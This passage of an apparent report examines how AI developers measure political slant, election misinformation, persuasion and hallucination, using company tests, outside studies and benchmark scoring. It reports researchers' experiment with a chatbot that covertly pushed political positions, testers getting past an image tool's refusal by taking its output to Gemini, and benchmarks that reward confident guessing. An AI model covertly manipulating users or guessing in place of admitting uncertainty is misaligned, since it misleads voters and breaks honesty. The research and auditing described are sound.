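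To check the grader, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade some of the same answers. The two models agreed on even-handedness 92 percent of the time, compared with 85 percent for human graders in a similar exercise. But graders often agree by chance when most pairs pass. Two graders who each passed 90 percent of pairs at random would agree on 82 percent of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), only 10 points below the rate for the two models.

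The graders differed most over Llama 4. In an appendix, Anthropic explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs in which one side got a clearly more persuasive answer, or in which one answer merely acknowledged that the issue was complex and that people disagree. Claude graded both kinds as failures. Llama 4's last place therefore depends partly on whether an evasive answer counts as fair treatment, and people could reasonably disagree about that.

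### Timing and motive

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 2023 | Academics place ChatGPT on the left and Llama on the right |
| Early 2024 | Anthropic starts training Claude on traits related to political balance |
| February 2024 | Google pauses Gemini's images of people |
| February 2025 | Anthropic reports a slant assessment of Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
| April 2025 | Meta reports less political lean in Llama 4 |
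| 23 July 2025 | President Trump signs the order on "woke AI" |
| 9 October 2025 | OpenAI publishes its test |
| 13 November 2025 | Anthropic publishes an automated version of its test |
| December 2025 | The White House issues purchasing rules under the order |

Reporters connected both companies' publications with the order. Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* points out that companies didn't yet know how to comply with the order. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* adds that White House guidance was due on 20 November, a week after Anthropic's release. Roytburg's (2025) *Anthropic says its latest model scores a 94% political ‘even-handedness’ rating* recounts that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had accused Anthropic of pushing liberal ideology. Fortune later corrected that article, saying it had mischaracterised when and why Anthropic began training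 against political bias.

Anthropic's claim about February 2025 is easy to check because it reported the assessment when it released the model. The claim about early 2024 is harder for outsiders to check, though Anthropic has published some of the traits, including one to answer so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. If the date is right, this training began more than a year before the order, but not necessarily before the political controversy, because Gemini's pictures also went viral in early 2024. By February 2025, Trump was back in office.

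OpenAI's dates are less informative. The company published its test 11 weeks after the order and described it as the result of months of work that built on a July update, so the work could have started shortly before or shortly after the order.

Companies had other reasons to build such tests in 2025. Automated graders made it practical to cover thousands of prompts, which Anthropic's earlier version couldn't have done because it needed so much human labour. Companies also had a commercial motive, since Americans in a 2025 study trusted neutral answers more and were more willing to use the models that gave them. But companies could have used the same graders to build a large new test of stereotypes, and customers had reasons to want neutral answers long before 2025. Political attention best explains why slant got the new tests and the announcements.

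The order probably influenced publication more than testing, at least at Anthropic. A company can train a fairer model without publicly ranking four rivals, but one that the White House accuses of liberal bias has good reason to publish such a ranking. OpenAI's results also reached conservative readers through Fox News, which obtained the company's report. Meta made its claims before the order, so if it was trying to please the administration, as Hanna believes, it did so without a rule to prompt it.

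### Disputes over the method

A model can be even-handed but inaccurate. GLAAD, an LGBTQ rights organisation, told Axios that Llama 4 had referred to discredited conversion therapy in some answers, and objected to presenting junk science as one side of a debate. Anthropic's test could encourage this, because its grader checks whether both answers give similarly strong evidence. A model may lose marks for making a weaker case where the evidence is weaker, but might pass if it invented a statistic for each side.

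The developers have a partial answer. OpenAI's grader doesn't penalise a model for correcting the user's facts, and it requires several viewpoints only where several are legitimate. Anthropic lists factual accuracy as a separate goal for Claude. Someone still has to decide which disputes are about facts and which are about values. The death penalty is an easy case, because people can agree on the facts and still disagree about whether it is right. Many disputes over immigration or crime are harder to classify because they involve both facts and values.

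The tests also measure slant against an American political middle. OpenAI used American party platforms, and The Decoder notes that the company developed its framework mainly for English and US contexts. OpenAI says early results suggest that the same five faults appear in other regions. Even if that is true, a question that sounds neutral in Texas could sound right-wing in Sweden.

Anthropic concedes that it mostly tested US politics. It also notes that the important topics keep changing, and suggests that an ideal test might weight topics by public opinion or "some other measure of salience". Its current test counts all topics equally. If a developer adopted such weights, a wave of news coverage about, say, transgender athletes would automatically increase that topic's share of the score, without any action by a senator or regulator.

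The other main complaint is that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each graded their own answers. Anthropic did publish its prompts and grading instructions, try other graders, and report that two rivals scored higher than its own models. But two language models can agree because they share a blind spot. The political scientist Andrew Hall of Stanford said in May 2025 that AI couldn't yet accurately predict how people would perceive an answer. If he was right, an automated grader can check whether an answer follows the developer's rules, but not whether voters of both parties would find it fair.

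### What outsiders measured

*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes how Hall and two colleagues put that question to voters. They gave 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies, then asked more than 10,000 Americans to rate the answers. On 18 of the questions, raters saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a stronger slant than Democrats did, but Democrats also perceived one in the models of seven of the eight companies. Instructing a model to be neutral made its answers seem less biased and higher in quality.

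In June 2026, the Washington Post ran a test modelled on that study. It recorded which side's arguments each answer contained, rather than asking people how the answers felt (Schaul, 2026, *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*). The Post has a content partnership with OpenAI, but that doesn't seem to have softened the results, because OpenAI's model did badly.

Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) covers Sweden's parliamentary election that autumn. Researchers gave six models 77 kinds of writing task on 107 political issues. This produced about 148,000 texts, or three for each combination of model, task and issue. They classified each text as positive, negative or neutral towards the proposal it addressed, and compared these positions with those of the Swedish parties.

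| Measurement | OpenAI | Google | xAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American raters, published May 2025 | Furthest left | Close to neutral | Second furthest left |
| Anthropic's test, November 2025 | 89% even-handed | 97% even-handed | 96% even-handed |
| Washington Post, June 2026 | Only left-leaning arguments in nearly every answer | Both sides in more than 90% of answers | Left-leaning arguments more often, on average |
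| Swedish election study, October 2026 | Mostly neutral and balanced | Near the middle | Far from the others on migration, crime and gender |

The studies agree that Google's models are close to neutral. This is some evidence of a lasting repair after 2024, but nobody ran these tests on Gemini before the image episode, so there is no baseline.

Anthropic's test and the American raters disagree about xAI and OpenAI, partly because they measure different things. The test rewards a model that argues either side equally well when told to, while the raters judged answers to open questions. A model could write equally good essays for both sides on request and still lean left when someone asks what the country should do about the death penalty. The model versions also differed, since xAI released Grok 4 after the raters' study came out.

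OpenAI's result in Sweden is harder to reconcile with the American ones. Sweden's political center may be further left, so an answer on health care that sounds left-wing to Americans would sound ordinary there. The writing tasks may also have produced more balanced answers than direct questions do.

One-sided coverage is among the five faults that OpenAI's own test penalises. Yet eight months after OpenAI reported a 30 percent reduction in bias, the Post found that answers to nearly every question gave arguments from only one side. The reduction may still be real, since older models might have done even worse, and the Post tested a later model with different questions. But the finding suggests that a model can score low on OpenAI's bias scale and still have a slant that outsiders easily detect. Finding out whether the slant has shrunk would require running the same outside test on both the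 old and new models.

None of these studies would reveal a bias towards governments. In July 2026, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, published *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, a report on models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The board found that some of these models were significantly less likely to criticise political regimes that restrict free expression. A model could have this bias even if it treated Democrats and Republicans identically. American politicians have given it far less attention than left-wing bias, and neither OpenAI's test nor Anthropic's was designed to find it.

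### Side by side in the system cards

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) groups the slant, BBQ and election tests together, as the June card did. Without standing instructions, Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3 percent for even-handedness, up from 94.9 percent for Mythos 5. On 1,350 pairs, that is roughly 23 failures instead of 69. Mythos 5.1 improved mainly on requests to write funny political stories and to try to persuade the user. Refusals fell from 5.1 to 2.1 percent. With so few failures left, the test may soon be unable to show differences between successive Claude models.

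BBQ has already reached that point for half of its questions. In one example, a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old meet a book club, and the model has to identify which of them was forgetful. When the text gives no clue, the right answer is that nobody can tell, and Mythos 5.1 got all of these questions right. When the text contained the answer, it was right 89.9 percent of the time, compared with 84.1 percent for Mythos 5. Anthropic has kept a demographic test that is partly saturated, and its newest model improved on both that test and the slant test. If the company had merely switched its effort from demographic bias to political slant, it probably would not show gains on both.

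OpenAI has kept demographic bias and political slant separate. Its July *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) includes a first-person fairness test that had already appeared in the April card for GPT-5.5. No slant test replaced it in the main safety sections of the GPT-6 Astra card. OpenAI's researchers told Axios in October 2025 that the company would publish more slant results in the coming months. Wherever those results appear, a buyer who relies on the July card will learn how ChatGPT treats different users but not how it treats different political parties.

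Running both tests also guards against overcorrection, the mistake Google made with Gemini. Mythos 5.1 has a slightly negative bias score (−0.91 percent) on the BBQ questions whose text contains the answer. It is marginally more likely to say the answer can't be determined if the correct answer would confirm a stereotype, such as when the text makes clear that the 78-year-old was the forgetful one. This is a small overcorrection of the kind that critics attributed to politics in Gemini's pictures.

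## Case history: misinformation and elections

In February 2024, technology companies promised to help protect that year's elections from deepfakes. The promises expired at the end of the year, and in April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the severe risks it tracks. But Anthropic still published election tests in 2026, and Google developed new ways to measure manipulation. Political pressure over speech may have influenced OpenAI, but nobody has produced direct evidence of it. The most reassuring study of AI persuasion can't explain the decision, because it appeared 19 months later.

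### Fakes, false answers and persuasion

AI could harm an election in several ways, and each needs its own test. Someone could use an image generator to fake a photograph of Dana Reyes, the fictional candidate, in handcuffs. A chatbot could tell voters about a conviction she doesn't have. It could also talk her supporters into voting for her opponent, perhaps without saying anything false.

| Danger | What a tester can measure | What a developer can do |
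| --- | --- | --- |
| People use AI to deceive | How often a model makes a fake on request | Refuse, label the output, ban accounts |
| A model repeats or invents false claims | Share of wrong answers to voters' questions | Correct the model, send voters to an election office |
| A model changes people's minds | How far opinions move after a conversation | Refuse to argue for a candidate or a conspiracy theory |

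### The 2024 accord

Companies announced *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) at the Munich Security Conference on 16 February. Twenty companies signed at first and the total eventually reached 27, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok. Before the announcement, fake audio had imitated President Biden discouraging Democrats from voting in New Hampshire's primary. Another recording had seemed to capture a leading candidate in Slovakia claiming to rig the vote, according to OPB's *Tech giants pledge action against deceptive AI in elections* (2024).

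The signatories limited the accord to convincing AI-generated audio, video and images that misrepresent candidates or officials, or that mislead voters about how to vote. It therefore covered the photograph of Reyes but not a chatbot's written claim about her conviction. It didn't cover persuasion by chatbots either.

The companies listed eight steps they would take "through 2024". In one, they promised to assess their models for the risk of deceptive election content, but they set no test or pass mark and didn't promise to publish the results. Most of the other steps concerned labelling AI content, finding it on social media and educating the public.

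Three months later, CyberScoop reported that policymakers and researchers were complaining of too little concrete action. The companies described their work up to September 2024 in the AI Elections Accord's *Progress Update*. Adobe's entry begins with work it did years before the accord, when it helped found two groups that promote content labels.

The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, rated these reports in *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) and concluded that voluntary promises were no substitute for enforceable rules and outside oversight. *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) explains that, for the ratings, the center accepted the companies' written claims as true and didn't check them independently. A company could therefore earn a good rating for a thorough report even if its safeguards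 didn't work.

The accord can't have prompted everything the companies did that year, because OpenAI had published its election plans a month earlier, in January 2024. Those plans included refusing to generate images of real candidates and directing Americans with voting questions to an official source. Public worry about deepfakes, which had reached Congress by 2019, could have prompted both the plans and the accord.

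### What AI did in the 2024 elections

Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1 percent of the misinformation about elections, politics and social issues that its fact-checkers rated during major elections in 2024. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, examined 78 election deepfakes and found that half weren't meant to deceive anyone. They judged that people could have made the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Both reviews could have missed fakes that nobody recognised as AI, and Meta was reporting on its own platforms.

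Covert influence operations also seemed weak. In May 2024, OpenAI published its first report on operations that had used its models, covering five of them. None scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads beyond its own accounts. Some operators used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts, as Tadepalli (2026) recounts in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* But OpenAI can report only the operations it catches, and those it misses may be more effective.

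It is hard to tell how much of this calm was due to safeguards. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had refused more than 250,000 requests for images of US candidates in the month before the election. Many of the people making those requests may have wanted a joke image without intending to deceive anyone, and the rest could have tried another image generator.

### Fakes in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns used far more AI two years later. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) reports that by October 2026 the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 AI-generated ads worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 cycle. These figures measure spending, and campaigns can use AI to make honest ads. But one of the ads showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic Senate candidate, laughing at cards that read "Death to America".

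The Brennan Center tested popular AI tools between February and August 2026. Every tool it asked for deceptive election content produced convincing fakes, including a forged federal memo claiming that millions of voters were ineligible and an invented raid on people registering voters. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes how weak some of the refusals were. When the testers asked for a picture of someone tampering with mail ballots, a tool from Runway, a video and image company, replaced the ballots with ordinary mail. The testers then gave the picture to Gemini, which put the ballots back when asked.

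Ahmed and Doyle (2026) report in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images* that the testers tried six image generators again in October and found real improvement at only one company. ChatGPT now answered election fraud prompts with cartoons. Gemini had stopped putting a visible watermark on its images, and Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting that it had refused to make in April. The response was much weaker than after the 2018 audit of face-analysis software, when all three named companies reduced their errors. However, the retest came only about two months after the main study ended, whereas the face-analysis companies had eight months.

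Labels have a similar weakness. California's AI Transparency Act requires companies to label images with information about their origin and to offer a free tool for detecting AI content. In *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (2026), Ahmed found that most chatbots didn't check for the labels after the law took effect, so a developer can label every image it generates and its own chatbot can still tell a voter that one of them is genuine.

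Influence operations had also become more capable. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and write their articles. The operatives aimed to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets, and some legitimate outlets published them. Deceiving an editor is harder than posting from an account with no followers, though publication doesn't show that readers believed the stories.

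### Wrong answers to voters

Developers did better at stopping chatbots from endorsing election myths. The Brennan Center's testers gave six chatbots false claims about rigged voting machines and voting by noncitizens, and none endorsed them, even under pressure. The chatbots still made factual mistakes in their rebuttals. Claude, for example, rejected the idea that someone could rig an election by bribing one worker, but wrongly added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present.

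Kevin Greene of Princeton tested answers to practical questions, such as when and where to vote and who is eligible. Accuracy was mostly about 92 to 95 percent and was lower in Spanish than in English or Chinese, according to Bode and Groome (2026) in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*.

The effect of an error rate depends on how many people ask. Only 8 percent of US adults told the Pew Research Center that they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. If each of them asked one question and 5 to 8 percent of the answers were wrong, about 4 to 6 in every 1,000 adults got a wrong answer. But in a survey by a political consultants' foundation, about two in five voters had received election details from an AI summary in a search engine. At the same error rate, 20 to 32 in every 1,000 voters would have got a wrong answer. A developer that tested only its chatbot could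 miss most of the people affected.

A model that answers questions about polling places accurately can still repeat a new lie. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a Russia-linked video falsely accused the Democratic Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated the video's claims, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. A fixed set of questions written in the summer couldn't have covered that video.

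Anthropic kept election tests in its system cards for June and September 2026, and added its multi-turn tests in July, four months before the midterms. The timing suggests elections themselves prompt some of this work. OpenAI's September card had no section on misinformation or persuasion, even though OpenAI was improving how ChatGPT handled election images around then.

### OpenAI drops persuasion

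OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to decide whether a model is too dangerous to release. The first version, from December 2023, covered four kinds of risk: cyber-attacks, weapons of mass destruction, models that act autonomously, and persuasion. OpenAI could not release a model whose risk was still "high" after safeguards. In August 2024, it rated GPT-4o's persuasion risk "medium". On political topics, the model's text was more persuasive than professional writing in 3 of 12 comparisons, though not on average.

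The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published on 15 April 2025, dropped persuasion and tracked only weapons, cyber-attacks and AI that improves itself. To be included, a risk had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Stealing an election through persuasion would be very serious, but it might not meet that definition.

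OpenAI said that persuasion didn't fit the criteria and that much of the problem needed society-wide solutions. It added that it already barred people from using its products to manipulate political views. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that persuasion was no longer even a category for further research. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now treat persuasion as a matter for society and regulators, or handle it within existing policies.

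The change also removed a possible obstacle to releasing products. On the old scale, "medium" meant roughly as persuasive as ordinary human writing, so a model that beat expert persuaders might have been rated "high". No evidence shows that OpenAI dropped the category for this reason, but it had a commercial interest in doing so.

OpenAI's later models still had safeguards against some forms of persuasion. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory with a model instructed to argue for or against it. Several leading models could substantially increase belief as well as reduce it. But GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released after dropping persuasion from its framework, almost entirely refused to promote the theories.

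Other pressures keep developers working on the subject. OpenAI signed the EU code, which requires it to assess harmful manipulation whether or not its own framework tracks it. Google's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes how to measure such manipulation in studies with people.

### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that models can persuade. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people in 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human, and rated it again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. The table gives the average shift towards the persuader's position, relative to the comparison group.

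| Human persuaders | Shift they produced | Additional shift from AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters chose the issues, were paid to research them for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. Many then spent another eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place. The coaching didn't significantly improve their results.

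The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it could deliver. It replied almost instantly with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write at human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, so a model may be able to persuade people with many unreliable claims.

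In the fourth experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, AI raised donations by 21.3 pence and professional canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence.

Most of the effect on opinions had faded when the researchers contacted people again 5 to 10 months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

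*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that seven models moved opinion more than standard campaign ads in experiments with 19,145 people. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

People in these experiments had agreed to talk about politics. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a more realistic danger, a chatbot that people use for everyday purposes but that secretly pushes a political position.

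Researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against each user's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Another used an ordinary chatbot. The third group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

The open conversation shifted attitudes about 11 times as much as covert persuasion did, by 0.36 standard deviations compared with 0.034. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the effects were equivalent to 21 percentage points for the open conversation and 1 for covert persuasion.

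The covert chatbot probably did little because people seldom gave it a chance to persuade them. That limit is realistic, but it means the result may not apply to someone who discusses politics with a chatbot every day. The study also doesn't test effects on votes for a candidate. A one-point shift is small for an individual, but it could decide a close election if a company or government produced it in millions of users.

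Campaigns have had trouble getting voters to listen. According to Tadepalli, one campaign that used AI to text voters in 2026 got replies from 1.7 percent of them, and between a tenth and a fifth of those who replied stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. That is about 2 to 3 of every 1,000 voters contacted. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, likewise argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once they are listening.

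Tadepalli also notes that Republicans paid for about 90 percent of the AI-generated ads in the midterms but lost heavily, and that polls had underestimated Democrats. This is weaker evidence, because many things affect an election and the Republicans might have done worse without the ads.

### Political pressure or a smaller danger?

The argument that political pressure played a role rests mainly on timing. In January 2025, Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States. In March, NIST dropped misinformation from its agreement with research partners. That same month, Jim Jordan, chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, asked 16 technology companies whether the Biden administration had pressed them to censor AI. OpenAI announced its new framework on 15 April, three days before NSF said it would stop funding some research against misinformation. A company that wanted to avoid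 accusations of censorship had good reason to say less about persuasion and false claims.

But Anthropic and Google faced the same politicians and kept working on elections or manipulation. The British government told its AI Security Institute to stop focusing on disinformation, yet researchers there helped run the experiments with expert persuaders. Political pressure may have made some companies cautious, but it didn't end the field's work on these problems.

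The other explanation is that the danger turned out smaller than people had feared. This fits the decline in interest in deepfakes after 2024, by which time reviews had found few that mattered. The accord's signatories had also promised action only through 2024, so it would have lapsed even without pressure to drop it.

That explanation fits OpenAI's decision on persuasion less well. The 2024 reviews mostly concerned fake images and influence operations, and they didn't measure whether a chatbot could change a voter's mind. OpenAI said persuasion didn't meet its criteria, not that tests had shown the danger to be small. Its definition of severe harm, which counts deaths and financial losses, accounts for the decision more directly than either explanation, though political pressure or commercial interest may have influenced that definition.

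## Case history: factual error and plain unreliability

OpenAI was measuring factual errors by March 2023, before US regulators brought their best-known cases over AI accuracy claims. The most likely reason is demand from customers who need correct answers, although nobody has documented how much it influenced the tests. Companies compete by advertising low error rates, but competition for high benchmark scores has also rewarded guessing, because most benchmarks give no credit for answering "I don't know." One leading leaderboard now deducts points for wrong answers.

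### The argument that nobody asks whether AI works

In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue that scholars, journalists and policymakers pay too little attention to whether AI products work at all. Even critics tend to believe developers' claims about their products. Someone who warns that an algorithm will manipulate voters assumes that it can. An auditor who checks whether hiring software selects men and women at similar rates may never ask whether it selects good employees.

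To show how AI fails, the researchers took a crowdsourced database of more than 800 incidents and kept 283, from 2012 to 2021, in which a failure of the technology caused the reported harm. They sorted the failures into ten types in four groups.

| Group | Type | Case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Impossible tasks | No logical basis | Researchers announced software in 2020 that inferred criminality from a person's face |
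| Impossible tasks | No adequate data | Predictive policing needs accurate records of when and where crimes occur, which don't exist |
| Engineering failures | Poor design | A testing company's voice recognition marked 97 percent of UK English tests as suspicious |
| Engineering failures | Poor implementation | Idaho based a formula for disability benefits on records so faulty that it had to discard two-thirds of them |
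| Engineering failures | Missing safety features | People could switch off a Nest smoke alarm by accident, because it responded to a wave of the hand |
| Failures after release | Changed conditions | Google's search engine answered a question about what to do during a seizure with a list of things not to do |
| Failures after release | Deliberate attack | 3D-printed masks can fool face recognition |
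| Failures after release | Unplanned use | Las Vegas police used unsuitable photographs in almost half of one year's face searches |
| Misleading communication | False claims | ScaleFactor sold "AI" bookkeeping that human accountants mostly did by hand |
| Misleading communication | Wrong purpose | Amazon promoted face recognition to police at a confidence setting that it later called too low |

The researchers picked these cases because something went wrong, so their list doesn't measure how often AI fails. The cases do show how differently people can describe the same failure. Witnesses in Congress had presented Amazon's false matches largely as a civil rights problem, while Raji and colleagues treat them as the result of selling a product for a job it couldn't reliably do.

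That description matters legally, because "where AI doesn't work, suddenly regulatory authority is easy to find". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against a misleading claim without proving that the company meant to deceive. State attorneys general have similar powers. A buyer can sue for breach of warranty if a product isn't fit for its ordinary purpose, though compensation is limited to roughly the price. A seller that knowingly lied may be guilty of fraud.

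Some remedies were less certain. People injured by a defective product can sue its maker, but as of 2022 no such case over defective software had ended in a verdict for the injured person. Raji and colleagues also recommend internal audits and performance requirements in purchasing contracts, but warn that companies rarely publish what their audits find.

An employer whose hiring software disadvantages women can normally defend it by showing that it predicts job performance. That defence fails if the software doesn't work, so a discrimination case also becomes easier to win.

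### How the argument has aged

The complaint about the press was overstated even then, because newspapers often mentioned AI's shortcomings. But a journalist can call a product clumsy without asking whether the company should sell it.

The complaint about policymakers is partly right. New York City's hiring law still requires a bias test but no test of whether the software works. However, NIST's 2023 framework and the federal "truth-seeking" principle of 2025 both cover accuracy, and Raji and colleagues had acknowledged US medical device rules and the draft EU AI Act as exceptions.

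The paper's dismissal of more dramatic fears has held up poorly. It calls loss of control over AI an extremely premature concern and says that warnings about misuse of language models rest on hype. Models have since beaten professional canvassers at persuasion. A system can now be dangerous because it works well and still fail at simple tasks.

### Why a model guesses

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, trace factual errors to two stages of development. In the first, a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn, but birthdays don't. To produce only true statements, the model would in effect have to be able to tell true statements from plausible false ones, and the researchers prove that its errors in the two tasks are connected:

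rate of false statements ≳ 2 × rate of misjudged statements

The second rate comes from a test with equal numbers of true and false statements. The relation is approximate because the full formula subtracts two small corrections. It implies that if 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. Dana Reyes, the fictional state senate candidate, would be at similar risk because few documents mention her.

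The result applies to the model before further training, which can teach it to say "I don't know". According to Kalai and colleagues, benchmarks discourage this. Suppose a question asks for the year Reyes was born, and the model's best guess has a 20 percent chance of being right. Most benchmarks award one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise, so guessing earns 0.2 points on average and admitting ignorance earns 0. If the benchmark deducted a point for an error, guessing would earn 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 points on average, and abstaining would score higher.

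With a one-point deduction for wrong answers, guessing raises the expected score only when the model is more than 50 percent sure. To set the threshold at another confidence level, *t*, the benchmark should deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A 90 percent threshold requires a deduction of 9 points, and a 75 percent threshold requires 3. (The paper gives 2 for 75 percent, which doesn't match its own formula.) The researchers want benchmarks to state the deduction in each question, so that a model can adjust to it and nobody has to agree on a single correct penalty.

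"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for answering "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but its rubric might still score "I don't know" below a passable answer that contains a false statement.

OpenAI's short-answer test, SimpleQA, shows how much this affects a ranking. *Introducing SimpleQA* (October 2024) sorts answers into correct, incorrect and not attempted. OpenAI's summary of its later paper, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), compares two of its small models on the test. The last column shows what each model would score per 100 questions if one point were deducted for each error.

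| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Score with deduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini (older) | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini (newer) | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |

The older model scores higher on accuracy but gives almost three times as many wrong answers as the newer one. The example suits OpenAI because it makes the newer product look better, but the arithmetic would be the same for any company.

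OpenAI argues that adding a few hallucination tests won't help much while hundreds of others reward guessing. That may overstate the effect of scoring. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that a benchmark's scoring directly affects what a model learns only if developers also train on the benchmark. Some developers do this with GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and a model that declines to give a number earns nothing in either training or testing. Otherwise, scoring influences models through people's decisions, such as when a team releases whichever version ranks highest.

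Declining to answer can also make a model less useful. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test built from a database of facts, two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, showed equally broad knowledge, each matching the reference description in 38.8 percent of cases. Llama declined more often and hallucinated in 30 percent of its responses, compared with 59 percent for Gemma. But GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of the questions, which would frustrate most users. The researchers suggest that a model without an answer should tell people where to find one.

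### Tests that penalise guessing

In November 2025, the testing company Artificial Analysis published a benchmark that deducts a point for each error. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, cite the OpenAI paper as a reason for the design. The first version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics, such as law, health and software. Models couldn't search the web, and the instructions told them that declining was better than a wrong answer. The formula is:

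net score = 100 × (correct − wrong) ÷ all questions

Only three of 36 models scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with 4.8, although it answered fewer questions correctly than GPT-5 (36 percent against 39 percent). GPT-5 gave a wrong answer instead of declining on 81 percent of the questions it didn't get right, for a net score of about −10. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, got just 16 percent right but scored higher than GPT-5, at about −6, because it declined so often. A model that refused every question would have scored 0 and come fourth, a weakness Jackson and colleagues acknowledge.

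Results a year later were far better. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, introduced in October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon still scored 54, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 on 46. Models did about as well on the private questions as on the public ones, so there is little sign that they had memorised the answers.

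Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68 percent. The published scores imply the following approximate breakdown. The last column shows the scores with three points deducted for each error, the penalty that corresponds to a 75 percent confidence threshold.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Net score | Score if errors cost 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | 2 |
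| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 | 45 |

Someone who can check answers easily might prefer Fable 5.1, which answers more questions correctly. A hospital would probably prefer Carbon. The last column is a rough guide, because a model might decline to answer more often if the instructions included a heavier penalty.

The "hallucination rate" on this scoreboard is the percentage of wrong answers among the questions a model failed to answer correctly, which also include those it declined or got partly right. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4 percent. Fable 5.1's rate is about 69 percent, even though it gets only 22 percent of all questions wrong.

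Artificial Analysis also changed its main ranking, much as the OpenAI paper had urged. For version 4.0 of its overall index, the company removed MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge test that gives no credit for abstaining, and added AA-Omniscience, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. Its version of a legal benchmark from Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, is even stricter, giving no credit to work that contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other criterion.

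### Easy questions and real conversations

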